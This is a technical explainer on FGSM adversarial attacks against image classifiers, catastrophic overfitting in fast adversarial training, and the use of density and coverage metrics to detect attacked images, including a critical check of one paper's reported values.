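FGSM fixes its sign pattern at the original image, so raising ε moves the image along a straight line until clipping begins. Along that line, the true class starts with a lead over the other classes and usually loses it. Near the start, the size of the lead and how fast it shrinks predict where this happens.

### Estimating the ε that flips the label

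Let z_y be the network's raw score for the true class and z_k its score for a rival class k. The margin m_k = z_y − z_k is positive while the true class is ahead of that rival. A step of ε against the signs of the margin's gradient changes the margin to about

$$m_k(x') \approx m_k(x) - \varepsilon\,\lVert \nabla m_k(x) \rVert_1$$

Setting this to zero gives the estimated ε at which the rival catches up:

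$$\varepsilon_k = \frac{m_k(x)}{\lVert \nabla m_k(x) \rVert_1}$$

With two classes, FGSM takes exactly this step, because the gradient of the loss is the margin's gradient multiplied by a negative number. With more classes, the gradient of the loss is minus the sum of the margins' gradients, each weighted by the network's probability for the corresponding rival class. FGSM then uses one sign pattern against all the rivals, and it may work better against some than others.

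Take an image of four mid-grey pixels, each at 0.5, that a network correctly labels as a 7.

| Rival | Margin | Gradient of the margin | L1 norm | Estimated ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.0 | (1, −2, 0.5, −0.5) | 4 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1.5 | (4, −3, 2, −1) | 10 | 0.15 |

The two gradients have the same signs, so a single step that darkens the first and third pixels and brightens the other two reduces both margins. At ε = 0.15 the pixels are 0.35, 0.65, 0.35 and 0.65. The lead over the 1 is gone, but the lead over the 9 is still 0.4, so the answer changes to 1 even though 9 was the runner-up. People often estimate the ε at which the answer changes from the top two scores alone, which here would give 0.25. It is safer to compute the estimate for every rival and take the smallest.

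Clipping raises the threshold because the entries of blocked pixels drop out of the L1 norm. If those entries make up half of the norm, the estimated ε doubles.

### When the gradient changes on the way

The estimate uses the slope at the original image for the whole journey. The exact change is the sum of the slopes at every point along the line. If s is the sign pattern of the step, then

$$m_k(x + \varepsilon s) = m_k(x) + \int_0^{\varepsilon} \nabla m_k(x + ts)\cdot s\; dt$$

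Suppose that in the example the 7's margin over the 1 shrinks at the predicted rate of 10 only until ε = 0.1, and at a rate of 2 after that. It would then reach zero at ε = 0.35 instead of 0.15. The 9 would overtake the 7 first, at ε = 0.25, so the classifier's answer would change later than predicted, and to a 9 instead of a 1.

Along a line of inputs, a ReLU network is exactly linear until a unit switches on or off, which changes the slope. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) found every such switch by tracing the line through the network layer by layer. The line from an image to its FGSM example crossed many linear pieces, and tended to cross more than a random line did. In one comparison on an ordinarily trained network, the median ratio of pieces crossed was 1.36. The gradient at the original image differed from the gradients along the line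 to the FGSM example by more than 250% on average.

Sotoudeh and Thakur conclude that these results falsify the assumption behind the linear explanation of adversarial examples. The results rule out exact linearity, but they don't show how wrong the flip estimate is, because the scores along the line depend only on the gradient's component in the direction of the step. The gradient's hundreds or thousands of other components can change a great deal without affecting those scores.

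Goodfellow and colleagues moved one image of a 4 forward and backward along its gradient-sign direction and plotted a maxout network's ten class scores against ε. Each score followed a few nearly straight segments. The score for 4 was highest only in a narrow range around ε = 0, and beyond that the wrong answers were stable over a wide range of ε. They inferred that adversarial examples fill broad continuous regions rather than scattered tiny pockets. The plot is good evidence about this line, but it covers only one image and one network.

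The prediction is stable at large ε partly because a ReLU or maxout network has a finite number of linear pieces, so any straight line through input space eventually enters its last one. There, each class's score changes linearly with ε, and the class whose score rises fastest eventually takes the lead and keeps it. Its lead also keeps growing, which explains why the predictions in the plot became extreme. A lead of 5 over a single rival gives a confidence of 99.3%. If the attack clips its output, the image stops changing at ε = 1, when every pixel with a non-zero gradient entry is fully black or fully white.

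### One large step or many small ones

PGD can end at a different image from FGSM because the gradient changes direction along the way. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, compared the two attack directions for a CIFAR-10 network during adversarial training at ε = 8/255. The cosine between the one-step attack and a 10-step PGD attack was 0.82, an angle of about 35 degrees. The one-step attack was therefore a fair but far from perfect approximation of the full attack.

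FGSM tests a single corner of the permitted region, whereas PGD can stop anywhere inside it. This difference matters little if the loss rises all the way to the edge of the region, but a network can learn to classify the corner correctly while misclassifying points between it and the original input.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Adversarial training with PGD is slow because each training step needs several extra gradients, while training on FGSM examples needs only one. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) showed that FGSM training could work if each attack started from a random point within ε of the image, though researchers had believed for years that it did not work. They named the failure that had misled earlier researchers catastrophic overfitting. When it happens, a network's accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to zero during training, but the network still resists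 the one-step attack it trains on.

The table gives their CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255, tested with 50-step PGD and ten random restarts. The values in the displacement column are calculated without accounting for clipping to the valid pixel range.

| Training attack | Typical displacement in training | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the original image | 1.74 | 85.2% | 0.0% |
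| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 1.42 | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 1.54 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 1.74 | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| Seven-step PGD | at most 1.74 | 82.5% | 50.7% |

A step of 16/255 is twice the budget ε, so it moves every pixel to the edge of its permitted range, wherever in that range the pixel started. Every pixel therefore changes by exactly ε, as in a plain FGSM step, and the method fails in the same way. Wong and colleagues concluded that the training examples need to span the whole permitted region.

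Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, disputed the role of randomness. They found that a random start does not reliably prevent the collapse and helps mainly by making the perturbation smaller. The table fits both explanations, since the two failed runs had the largest displacements and the least variety.

Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, took images that a network classified correctly both before the attack and at full ε, and tested 100 points on the line between the two. They counted the images that the network misclassified at one or more of these points. For these images, a smaller step fooled the network even though the full step in the same direction did not. Early in training there were none. In a long run with random starts, they appeared at the 22nd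 epoch, just as accuracy under PGD collapsed. They disappeared around the 45th epoch, when robustness recovered, and came back permanently soon after the 70th.

Their remedy is to test a few evenly spaced points along each FGSM step and train on the first one the network misclassifies. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 test images.

| Training method | No attack | FGSM | 50-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
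| One step, random start | 84.5% | 95.1% | 0.1% |
| One step, first of three points that fools the network | 87.7% | 50.5% | 33.9% |
| Seven-step PGD | 84.4% | 51.5% | 40.5% |

Kim and colleagues' remedy prevented the collapse, but the network was still less robust than one trained with seven-step PGD. They also gave every image the same reduced ε, set to their method's average for each epoch. The network still collapsed, so reducing the average perturbation is not enough by itself.

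The collapsed network was more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. When the attack skipped images that the network already misclassified, accuracy was 84.4%, so nearly all of the correct answers stayed correct. Applying FGSM to the misclassified images too raised accuracy by 11 points, because the network then classified about two-thirds of them correctly.

A likely reason is that FGSM uses the true label to compute its step, so the pattern it adds can carry information about that label. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) proposes a similar explanation. It compares the pattern to the trigger in a backdoor attack, where a network has learned a fixed response to a mark added to the input.

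### What happens during the collapse

The collapse looks instantaneous in training logs because they usually record one result per epoch. Pan saved checkpoints every 25 to 100 batches. The cosine between the one-step and 10-step attacks fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before robustness failed. Within the next 100 batches, accuracy under 10-step PGD dropped from 44% to 11%, accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%, and the cosine reached 0.00, about what two random directions would give.

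The images with the smallest margins tended to fail first, which agrees with the flip estimate because the margin is in its numerator. About 16% of the previously robust images failed at least 100 batches before the median one, and the order was similar in a second, independently trained network. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) found that training on images with large gradients brought on the collapse at smaller step sizes. Large gradients also lower the estimated threshold, because the estimate's denominator is the size of the margin's gradient.

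Pan's results seem to conflict with Kim's on small steps. Kim's group found that small steps were the dangerous ones, but during Pan's collapse, accuracy rose to 86% under a weak attack of three steps of 2/255, which can change a pixel by at most 6/255. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) suggests that both results can hold at different points in training. In its batch-by-batch record, steps of every size along the FGSM direction first became ineffective. A few hundred batches later, small steps began to fool the network more often than large ones, as a new decision boundary formed around the attacked images.

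Training does not undo the damage because the training loss barely changes when robustness collapses. Pan moved a network's weights in a straight line from their running average, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights. The training loss changed by no more than 7.5%, while robust accuracy fell by 69% to 77%. Resetting the weights to the running average whenever robustness dropped prevented the collapse in all of Pan's runs with a more elaborate one-step method, but it did not work for plain FGSM training.

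One-step training is now competitive with multi-step training but still unreliable. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) retrained more than twenty methods under identical conditions and tested them with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. On CIFAR-10, the best one-step methods reached about 50% accuracy under attack, against 50.5% for PGD training with averaged weights, in less than half the training time. One method, ELLE, averaged 32% with a standard deviation of 25 points over three runs, which suggests that only some runs collapsed. The random-start method of Wong and colleagues varied by 5 points.

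The choice of step also matters. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) links the onset of the collapse to gradients becoming concentrated in a few pixels, which is also when a sign step differs most from the gradient. It replaces the sign step with one that accounts for the sizes of the gradient's entries. When the FGSM step was restored, the same training recipe collapsed on one of three random seeds.

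The ε at which the collapse begins varies with how the network is trained. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) reports that it began at ε = 8 (on a scale of 0 to 255) for a network trained from scratch on photographs. When the researchers adapted an existing network by training only small added modules, the collapse began at 16. When they adjusted only the network's bias terms, training was stable below 24. Perhaps a network with fewer adjustable parameters is less able to learn a special response to the attack.

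### Where the gradient vanishes

A one-step attack can also fail because the gradient is nearly zero. *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume* (Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko, 2026) sampled 100,000 points and measured the size of the decision boundary by the share that FGSM could push across it with a very small ε. The result is a lower bound, because it leaves out any part of the boundary that the attack misses.

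Points far from the boundary often had vanishingly small gradients, many of which came out as exactly zero when computed. This became more common when training continued long after the test loss had reached its lowest value. FGSM was therefore much less effective at points that were not reasonably close to the training data, and the paper recommends a different attack there.

The two-class loss gradient contains the factor 1/(1 + eᵐ), which is about two billionths at a margin m of 20. This factor doesn't change the gradient's signs in exact arithmetic, but rounding can. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the probability of the leading class rounds to exactly 1 once the margin exceeds about 17. The part of the gradient that would lower that class's score then disappears, and the attack can only try to raise the rivals' scores. At margins of around 100, the rivals' probabilities round to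 zero, so the whole gradient is zero and FGSM returns the input unchanged.

An unchanged answer at such a point is no evidence that the boundary is far away. Computing the flip estimate from the raw scores makes it more informative there, because the margin's gradient does not contain the vanishing factor. The estimate still assumes that the slope is constant all the way to the boundary. Burfitt and colleagues kept ε between 0.0003 and 0.003, less than one grey level, partly because they expect FGSM to become less accurate over longer distances.

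### Error and distance as ε grows

Whether a classifier is wrong depends on which class it scores highest, while an input's distance from real data does not depend on the classifier. As ε grows, either can therefore change without the other.

The error rate sometimes rises with displacement, as it did for the digits in the PyTorch tutorial. For ImageNet photographs, however, the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) cites an FGSM error rate that stayed between about 63% and 69% as ε rose from 2 to 32 on a scale of 0 to 255. For a 224×224 colour photograph, that change in ε raises the unclipped displacement from 3 to 49.

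Catastrophic overfitting can reverse the relationship between distance from the original image and attack success. Some of the images in Kim's experiment fooled the network partway along the step but not at the end. Iterated attacks change in a similar way. *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* (2020) tracked the displacement of a 10-step attack while a network trained on FGSM examples. When the network collapsed, the attack succeeded far more often and its displacement fell, although its budget was the same.

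A classifier's confidence is also a poor guide to how far an input is from the data manifold. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 images of random noise to a maxout network trained on MNIST. The network gave some digit a probability above 50% for 98% of the images, and its average confidence in those answers was 93%.

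## Density and coverage as attack strength grows

Density and coverage, two measures from research on image generators, can be used to judge whether an input has left the data. Both compare inputs directly with real samples by counting neighbours. In 2022, two researchers computed both measures for gradient-sign attacks at strengths from ε = 0 to ε = 1. On all three of their datasets, density rose at first, as if the attacked images were moving closer to the data.

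### Balls around real samples

*Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (Naeem, Oh and colleagues, 2020) defines density and coverage using k-nearest-neighbour balls. Each ball is centred on a real sample, and its radius is the distance to that sample's k-th nearest real neighbour, so the balls are small where real samples are crowded and large where they are sparse. The inputs under test, called queries, may be generated images or attacked ones.

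An older measure, precision, is the share of queries that lie in at least one ball. Density counts how many balls each query lies in. With N real samples and M queries Y₁, …, Y_M, it is

$$\text{density} = \frac{1}{kM}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left(\text{number of balls that contain } Y_j\right)$$

Coverage looks at the same balls from the other side:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{number of balls that contain at least one query}}{N}$$

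Coverage lies between 0 and 1. Density can exceed 1, and reaches N/k if every query lies in every ball.

As an example, take five real samples on a line, at 0, 1, 2, 4 and 9, with k = 2.

| Real sample | Distance to second-nearest real sample | Ball |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −2 to 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 to 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 to 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 to 7 |
| 9 | 7 | 2 to 16 |

Suppose the queries are at 0.5, 1.5 and 12. The first lies in three balls, the second in four and the third in one, for a total of eight. Density is 8/(2 × 3), or 1.33. Every query lies in some ball and every ball contains some query, so precision and coverage are both 1.

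The query at 12 is further out than any real sample, but the isolated sample at 9 has a ball wide enough to contain it. If all three queries were at 12, precision would still be 1, while density would fall to 0.5 and coverage to 0.2. Naeem and colleagues introduced density because outliers can keep precision high in this way. In their illustration, queries cluster around one outlier, and precision is 100% while density is 60%.

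### What clean data should score

If the queries and the real samples are independent draws from the same distribution, the expected density and coverage follow from a symmetry argument.

The expected density of a query drawn from the same distribution as the real samples is exactly 1. If the query and the other N − 1 real samples are ranked by distance from one real sample, the query is equally likely to hold any of the N places. It lies inside that sample's ball if it is among the k nearest, which has probability k/N. Over all N balls, the query lies in k on average, and density divides this count by k.

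For coverage, list the distances from one real sample to the other N − 1 real samples and to all M queries. The ball is empty if the k nearest are all real. The nearest is real with probability (N − 1)/(M + N − 1), the next with probability (N − 2)/(M + N − 2), and so on, so

$$\text{expected coverage} = 1 - \frac{(N-1)(N-2)\cdots(N-k)}{(M+N-1)(M+N-2)\cdots(M+N-k)}$$

Neither result depends on the type of data or the number of dimensions. When the numbers of queries and real samples are equal and large, expected coverage approaches 1 − 1/2ᵏ, which is 0.969 for k = 5. When there are far fewer queries than real samples, expected coverage is only about kM/N. Low coverage on clean data may therefore be due only to a small query set.

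These values are averages, so a single run can differ from them. Naeem and colleagues include an example with their code that draws 10,000 real samples and 10,000 queries from the same normal distribution in 1,000 dimensions. At k = 5, coverage is 0.974 and density is 1.056. Precision is only 0.477, although the two distributions are identical.

The argument doesn't work in reverse, because queries that differ from the data can also have a density of 1. Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025), in *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*, give an example with k = 2 in which two queries lie in three balls each and a third lies in none. The scores are 1.5, 1.5 and 0, so the average is 1 despite the bad query. Their corrected version caps each query's score.

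Density can exceed 1 even when two distributions differ, so a value above 1 does not indicate extra quality. In *The Fault in Our Metrics*, Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026) drew two visibly different pentagons of points and, with k = 1, measured a density of 2.5, with precision and coverage both equal to 1. In *Position*, Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025) report densities of around 200 in high-dimensional tests where the two distributions differed, compared with about 1 when they were identical. They conclude that no current measure of this kind can show whether samples are good in absolute terms.

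### The attack-strength experiment

Venkatesh and Steinbach (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Batches*, wanted to flag attacked images without inspecting the classifier. They used three sets of 28×28 images: MNIST, PathMNIST (colour images of tissue in nine classes) and OrganMNIST (greyscale abdominal CT scans in eleven classes). For each dataset, they trained a convolutional network on most of the images and attacked it with the rest. Before the attack, the networks' accuracy was 99.2% on MNIST, 96% on PathMNIST and 99.1% on OrganMNIST.

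The training images served as the real samples. The held-out images served as the queries, first clean and then attacked. The main results use k = 5 and distances between raw pixels. The FGSM budget ε ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05.

| Dataset | Clean density | Density under FGSM | Clean coverage | Coverage under FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.997 | Rises, then drops below the clean value after ε = 0.38 | 0.39 | Peaks at 0.46, drops below the clean value after ε = 0.28 |
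| OrganMNIST | 1.01 | Peaks at 1.17, falls to 0.22 | 0.34 | Ranges from 0.36 down to 0.003 |
| PathMNIST | 0.83 | Climbs to 4.56 | 0.49 | Peaks sharply at ε = 0.18, then falls |

The values 0.38, 0.28 and 0.18 lie between the tested steps, so they are approximate readings of the curves.

On MNIST, density crosses its clean value near ε = 0.38 and coverage does so near ε = 0.28, so Venkatesh and Steinbach can't be right that both measures differ noticeably from their clean values over the full range of ε. A detector that used only one measure would miss attacks near that measure's crossing, but a detector that used both could still rely on the other.

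The clean and attacked queries come from the same held-out images, so comparing them is more sensitive than judging the absolute values alone. On OrganMNIST, density rises from 1.01 to 1.17 for the same 4,708 images. Someone monitoring a deployed classifier would not have the clean versions and would have to judge a density of 1.17 on its own, even though two samples from one distribution can give a density of 1.06.

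### Entering the balls and leaving them

Venkatesh and Steinbach attribute the rise and fall in density to a small ε moving the attacked images into more of the balls around real images and a larger ε moving them out again. They suggest that on PathMNIST the attacked images enter the balls and stay there because they lie close to the clean images.

The evidence for this account is the density curve. Density is the number of balls per query, so a rise shows that the images entered more balls, but not that they came nearer to real images. Venkatesh and Steinbach did not measure that distance. An image can also enter more balls by moving toward the middle of the data cloud, where there may be no real images.

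PathMNIST is the hardest case for their account. At ε = 1, a clipped attack pushes nearly every colour value to 0 or 1, so most pixels take one of eight pure colours, such as black, red or cyan. Without clipping, many values would lie outside the valid range. Neither kind of image resembles a photograph of tissue, yet density is more than five times its value for clean images, so it isn't measuring closeness to real tissue images here.

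The MNIST rise is harder to interpret because it occurs at strengths where the digits are still legible. Even a random step at ε = 0.1 moves a digit off the manifold by most of the step's length. If density rises there too, it is increasing as the digits move away from the manifold, when it should decrease.

### The collapse into one class

As ε grew, the networks predicted the same class for more and more images. On MNIST, 8 was the dominant prediction beyond ε = 0.55, and on PathMNIST one tissue type dominated at high ε. OrganMNIST results were similar to those on MNIST. Venkatesh and Steinbach use this pattern to explain why coverage falls, as the attacked images become less varied, and why density rises on PathMNIST, as the attacked images cluster in a small region.

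The main results use only pixel distances, so a shared prediction can't directly cause the change in either density or coverage. A network may classify thousands of images as an 8 even when they are far apart in pixel space.

Their evidence about position is more relevant. They projected the images into a low-dimensional map and compared the clusters of images that the network assigned to each class. On PathMNIST, the attacked images gathered in a confined area of the map at high ε, but on MNIST the cluster of predicted 8s grew in volume as it gained images. The cluster centres had moved at every ε on MNIST and PathMNIST, but only after ε = 0.5 on OrganMNIST. Such a map distorts distances, so it can suggest crowding in pixel space but can't prove it.

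The reported figures for OrganMNIST are a more direct sign of crowding. Density times kM is the total number of times that a query lies in a ball. For clean images this is about 23,800, spread over about 18,400 balls, or 1.3 queries per occupied ball. At ε = 1 the total is about 5,200. If the lowest coverage, 0.003, also occurs at ε = 1, only about 160 balls would account for the whole total, with an average of 32 queries each.

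Salvy and colleagues found an extreme case of this in images from one CIFAR-10 generator. The images had a density of 2.47 at k = 5, which appears excellent. Of the 50,000 balls around real images, 48,373 contained no generated images, while four contained more than 10,000 each. Those four surrounded unusual photographs, such as a nearly uniform grey ship and a cat against a background of the same colour. Limiting every ball's radius to the median reduced the density to 0.00. Nobody has published the same count for PathMNIST, but a few crowded balls would produce its combination of rising density and falling coverage.

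### The boundary attack

Venkatesh and Steinbach also tried the boundary attack, which uses only the network's predicted label. It starts with an image from another class and moves it toward the original in small random steps, as long as the predicted label still differs from the original's class. The table gives the results for the held-out images, with a range where density varied with batch size.

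| Dataset | Clean density | Attacked density | Clean coverage | Attacked coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.11 to 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.004 |
| OrganMNIST | 0.96 to 1.05 | 2.2 to 3.1 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| PathMNIST | 0.83 | 10.12 | 0.49 | 0.65 |

Density falls by about a factor of six on MNIST but rises twelvefold on PathMNIST. A detector therefore needs a clean reference value for each dataset and has to treat a departure from that value in either direction as suspicious.

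The size of the changes is surprising, because the boundary attack is designed to end as close to the original image as possible. If it had succeeded, the attacked images should have stayed in mostly the same balls. The attack may have stopped too early, but the paper doesn't report the displacements needed to check this. Venkatesh and Steinbach conclude only that the boundary attack produced more abnormal images than FGSM did.

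### Mixed batches and embeddings

A real batch might contain only a few attacked images, so Venkatesh and Steinbach also mixed attacked and clean images. The table shows the results for the boundary attack.

| Share of attacked images | MNIST density | MNIST coverage | OrganMNIST density | OrganMNIST coverage | PathMNIST density | PathMNIST coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.01 | 0.14 | 1.01 | 0.34 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
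| 25% | 0.80 | 0.11 | 1.41 | 0.30 | 3.00 | 0.51 |
| 50% | 0.59 | 0.07 | 1.86 | 0.27 | 4.92 | 0.56 |
| 75% | 0.39 | 0.04 | 2.29 | 0.25 | 7.91 | 0.59 |

For FGSM, the curves for mixed batches likewise lay between those for clean and fully attacked batches. Density is an average over queries, so a batch that is one-quarter attacked necessarily moves about a quarter of the way from the clean value to the fully attacked one. The mixed batches therefore add little evidence beyond the unmixed ones.

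They do show how large a signal a detector would have. Venkatesh and Steinbach consider a 25% share enough to flag a batch, but that depends on how much density varies between clean batches, and they leave formal statistical tests to later work. For FGSM, a 25% share would not change the density at a strength where the density curve crosses its clean value.

The experiment also used each network's last-layer embeddings in place of pixels. Density and coverage again differed between clean and attacked images on all three datasets, but the curves had very different shapes. Some difference is expected because the attack works by changing what the last layer computes, so it is weak evidence about how far attacked images are from real images in pixel space.

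Density also depends heavily on the choice of embedding. For one set of generated digits, Naeem and colleagues measured a density of 0.047 with a network trained on ImageNet photographs and 0.491 with an untrained network.

### Checking the clean coverage

The coverage formula needs only N, M and k, so anyone can check whether a reported clean value is plausible. A second check uses the reported density. Queries lie in balls kM × density times in total, and each occupied ball accounts for at least one of these, so

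$$\text{coverage} \le k \times \text{density} \times \frac{M}{N}$$

The formula for expected coverage assumes that queries and real samples come from the same distribution. The upper limit holds for any real samples, any queries, and balls of any size.

| Dataset | Real samples N | Queries M | Expected coverage | Upper limit from the clean density | Reported clean coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
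| MNIST | 67,900 | 2,100 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.39 with FGSM, 0.14 with the boundary attack |
| OrganMNIST | 54,142 | 4,708 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| PathMNIST | 101,821 | 5,359 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.49 |

The OrganMNIST value matches the formula to two decimal places. The PathMNIST value is more than twice what is possible with its sample sizes. For MNIST, Venkatesh and Steinbach report two different clean values, although they say the reference values were the same in both experiments. Only 0.14 is possible. They also give the number of MNIST training images as 67,000 in one place, but using that number would not change the expected value at two decimal places.

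The results for the mixed batches confirm that the boundary experiment on MNIST used the stated sizes. If the attacked digits occupy no balls of their own, which is nearly true at a coverage of 0.004, a batch that is 25% attacked behaves like 1,575 clean queries, for which the formula gives 0.11. For batches that are 50% and 75% attacked, it gives 0.07 and 0.04. All three match the reported values.

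Clean coverage below the expected value suggests that the queries are not a fair sample of the data. For example, they might lack some kinds of image, include near-duplicates, or have been preprocessed differently. Coverage moderately above that value can occur if the queries are spread more evenly than independent draws would be.

None of these can push coverage above the upper limit. Errors in the neighbour search can't either, because the limit applies whatever the sizes of the balls. The remaining explanations are that N, M or k differed from the stated values, or that density and coverage came from different runs or inconsistent code. A coverage of 0.39 on the 70,000 MNIST images at k = 5 would require about 6,600 queries instead of 2,100. With the stated sizes, k would have to be about 16 for MNIST and 13 for PathMNIST, so no single change of k would explain both.

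The formulas printed in the paper don't resolve the question. They test whether a query lies in the union of all the balls rather than in each ball separately, so coverage computed that way could only be 0 or 1. The code must have computed something else, presumably the measures as Naeem and colleagues define them.

The errors affect the coverage curves more than the density curves, because expected density is 1 regardless of sample size. MNIST's clean density of 0.997 is close to that value, while PathMNIST's 0.83 is noticeably low. If the unknown settings stayed the same at every ε, the MNIST coverage curve may still have the right shape, a rise followed by a fall, but its peak of 0.46 has no clear meaning. OrganMNIST has the only FGSM coverage curve that passes both checks, and it hardly rises, from 0.34 to 0.36, before it collapses.

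Even correct coverage values are comparable only between query sets of the same size. Venkatesh and Steinbach estimated the uncertainty of both measures from batches of 100 images. For a clean batch of that size against the full MNIST training set, expected coverage is 0.007, a twentieth of the value for all 2,100 queries. They observed that coverage rose steadily with batch size and called this a weakness of the measure. The formula predicts that rise, so comparing each batch's coverage with the expected value for its size corrects for it.

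## Why a neighbour count can rise while inputs leave the data

The early rise in density on MNIST doesn't show that the attacked digits moved nearer the data manifold. Density adds up contributions from many real samples, most of which may be far away, whereas distance to the manifold depends only on its nearest point.

Four real samples at the corners of a square show the difference. If the sides have length 1 and k = 2, every ball has radius 1. A query just outside one corner, 0.14 from the sample there, lies only in that sample's ball, so its density is 0.5. If the query moves to the centre of the square, it lies in all four balls and its density rises to 2, but it is now 0.71 from the nearest real sample, five times as far as before.

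### When a perturbed input enters a ball

Let xᵢ be a real sample whose ball has radius rᵢ, and let s be the sign pattern of the attack, with +1, −1 or 0 for each pixel. The attacked input x + εs lies in the ball if

$$\lVert x - x_i \rVert^2 - 2\varepsilon\, s\cdot(x_i - x) + \varepsilon^2 \lVert s \rVert^2 \le r_i^2$$

The first term is the old squared distance. The term linear in ε reduces the new squared distance if the step points toward xᵢ. The quadratic term always increases it, and ‖s‖² is the number of pixels that change.

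An input that starts outside a ball can enter it only if the linear term is larger than the quadratic one, that is, if s·(xᵢ − x) exceeds ε‖s‖²/2. Density rises only if the inputs enter more balls than they leave, so the perturbation must point toward enough real samples at once.

Random noise without clipping almost never moves an image x closer to another image xᵢ. For a random sign pattern s, s·(xᵢ − x) averages zero, and its typical size is the distance between the two images. If the images are 10 apart and ε = 0.1, the linear term in the squared distance is typically about 2 in either direction, while the quadratic term adds 7.8 on an MNIST digit. The noise would have to point toward xᵢ about four times as strongly as usual to keep the distance the same. A rise in density under an unclipped attack would therefore be evidence that the step points toward other images.

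### How far the MNIST digits moved

The MNIST density curve crossed its clean value near ε = 0.38. If every pixel had moved by that amount, the quadratic term would be 784 × 0.38², or about 113, and the displacement would be 10.6. The variances of MNIST's pixels sum to about 53, so two digits drawn at random are typically about √106, or 10.3, apart. Each ball reaches only as far as the fifth-nearest of 67,900 digits, so most balls have a radius much smaller than 10.3.

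No choice of signs could offset such a large quadratic term. In a purely black-and-white digit, a pixel that moves by 0.38 without clipping ends at −0.38, 0.38, 0.62 or 1.38, which is at least 0.38 from both black and white. The whole image is then at least 10.6 from every black-and-white digit. Almost no ball would contain it, so density would be close to 0 rather than 1. MNIST digits have some grey pixels along the edges of their strokes, but too few to change this result. The pixels therefore can't all have moved by 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1.

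Clipping, zero gradients and input scaling could each have shortened the step.

| Assumption at ε = 0.38 | Squared displacement on a 0-to-1 scale |
|---|---|
| Every pixel moves by the full amount | 113 |
| Clipping cancels half of the moves | 57 |
| Pixels run from −1 to 1, no clipping | 28 |
| Pixels are divided by their standard deviation of 0.31, no clipping | 11 |

Clipping also changes the linear term, because the pixels that still move all head toward the opposite end of the range.

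An image whose whole gradient rounds to zero doesn't move at any ε, so it keeps its clean ball count. On OrganMNIST, the attacked images occupied only about 160 balls at the lowest coverage. An unchanged image lies in about five balls, so at most a few dozen of the 4,708 images can have stayed in place. Many pixels may still have been unchanged in the images that did move.

Venkatesh and Steinbach used Foolbox for the attack but don't report the clipping bounds, the input scale, the share of zero gradients or the displacement, so nobody can convert the ε axis of their curves into distance without rerunning the experiment.

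### Hubs

*Hubs in Space* (Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović, 2010) studies the same count under another name. A point's count is the number of other points in the dataset that have it among their k nearest neighbours, which is also the number of balls that contain it. In high dimensions, many points have a count of zero and a few, called hubs, have very large counts. The tendency to produce hubs is called hubness.

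Hubs tend to lie near the middle of the data. In a test with 10,000 normally distributed points and k = 5, the rank correlation between a point's count and its distance from the mean was −0.05 in 3 dimensions and −0.88 in 20. The skewness of the counts, which is zero for a symmetric distribution, rose from 0.1 in 3 dimensions to 19 in 100 dimensions.

Distances between points become nearly equal in high dimensions, so a small difference can decide which point is nearest. *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs* (Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni, 2025) illustrates this with 10,000 distances between normally distributed points in 300 dimensions. None was below 20, and most were around 25. A point slightly nearer the mean than the rest becomes the nearest neighbour of many others, although it is still far from all of them.

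Shigeto, Shimbo and Matsumoto (2018), in *A Fast and Easy Regression Technique for k-NN Classification*, give the size of the advantage. Take normally distributed data in d dimensions with standard deviation σ in each, and two samples whose squared distances from the mean differ by γ standard deviations. A random query's expected squared distance to the more central sample is smaller by

$$\gamma\,\sigma^2\sqrt{2d}$$

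For d = 100 and γ = σ = 1, this is 14, or 7% of the typical squared distance of 200. A change of that size can multiply the neighbour count several times, because a sample's five nearest neighbours among 10,000 come from the extreme tail of the distances.

This undermines the usual reading of the density score. Naeem and colleagues intended it to reward queries in regions where real samples are densely packed, but Radovanović and colleagues point out that hubs in high dimensions lie in regions of low probability density. In 100 dimensions, hardly any normally distributed points are near the mean, so a query there would be highly unusual yet have a huge density score.

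Real data usually form clusters, and the hubs lie near the cluster centres. For 2,000 handwritten digits described by 240 pixel values each, a digit's neighbour count had a correlation of −0.21 with its distance from the overall mean and −0.74 with its distance from the nearest cluster centre. Moving toward the average of similar digits is therefore more likely to raise density than moving toward the average of all digits.

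### Inside and outside a sphere

*GICDM* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2026) shows that high dimension alone doesn't create hubs. Points spread evenly over a sphere have none, because no point is more central than another. But an attack can move an input off the sphere, and the input's density depends heavily on whether it moves inward or outward.

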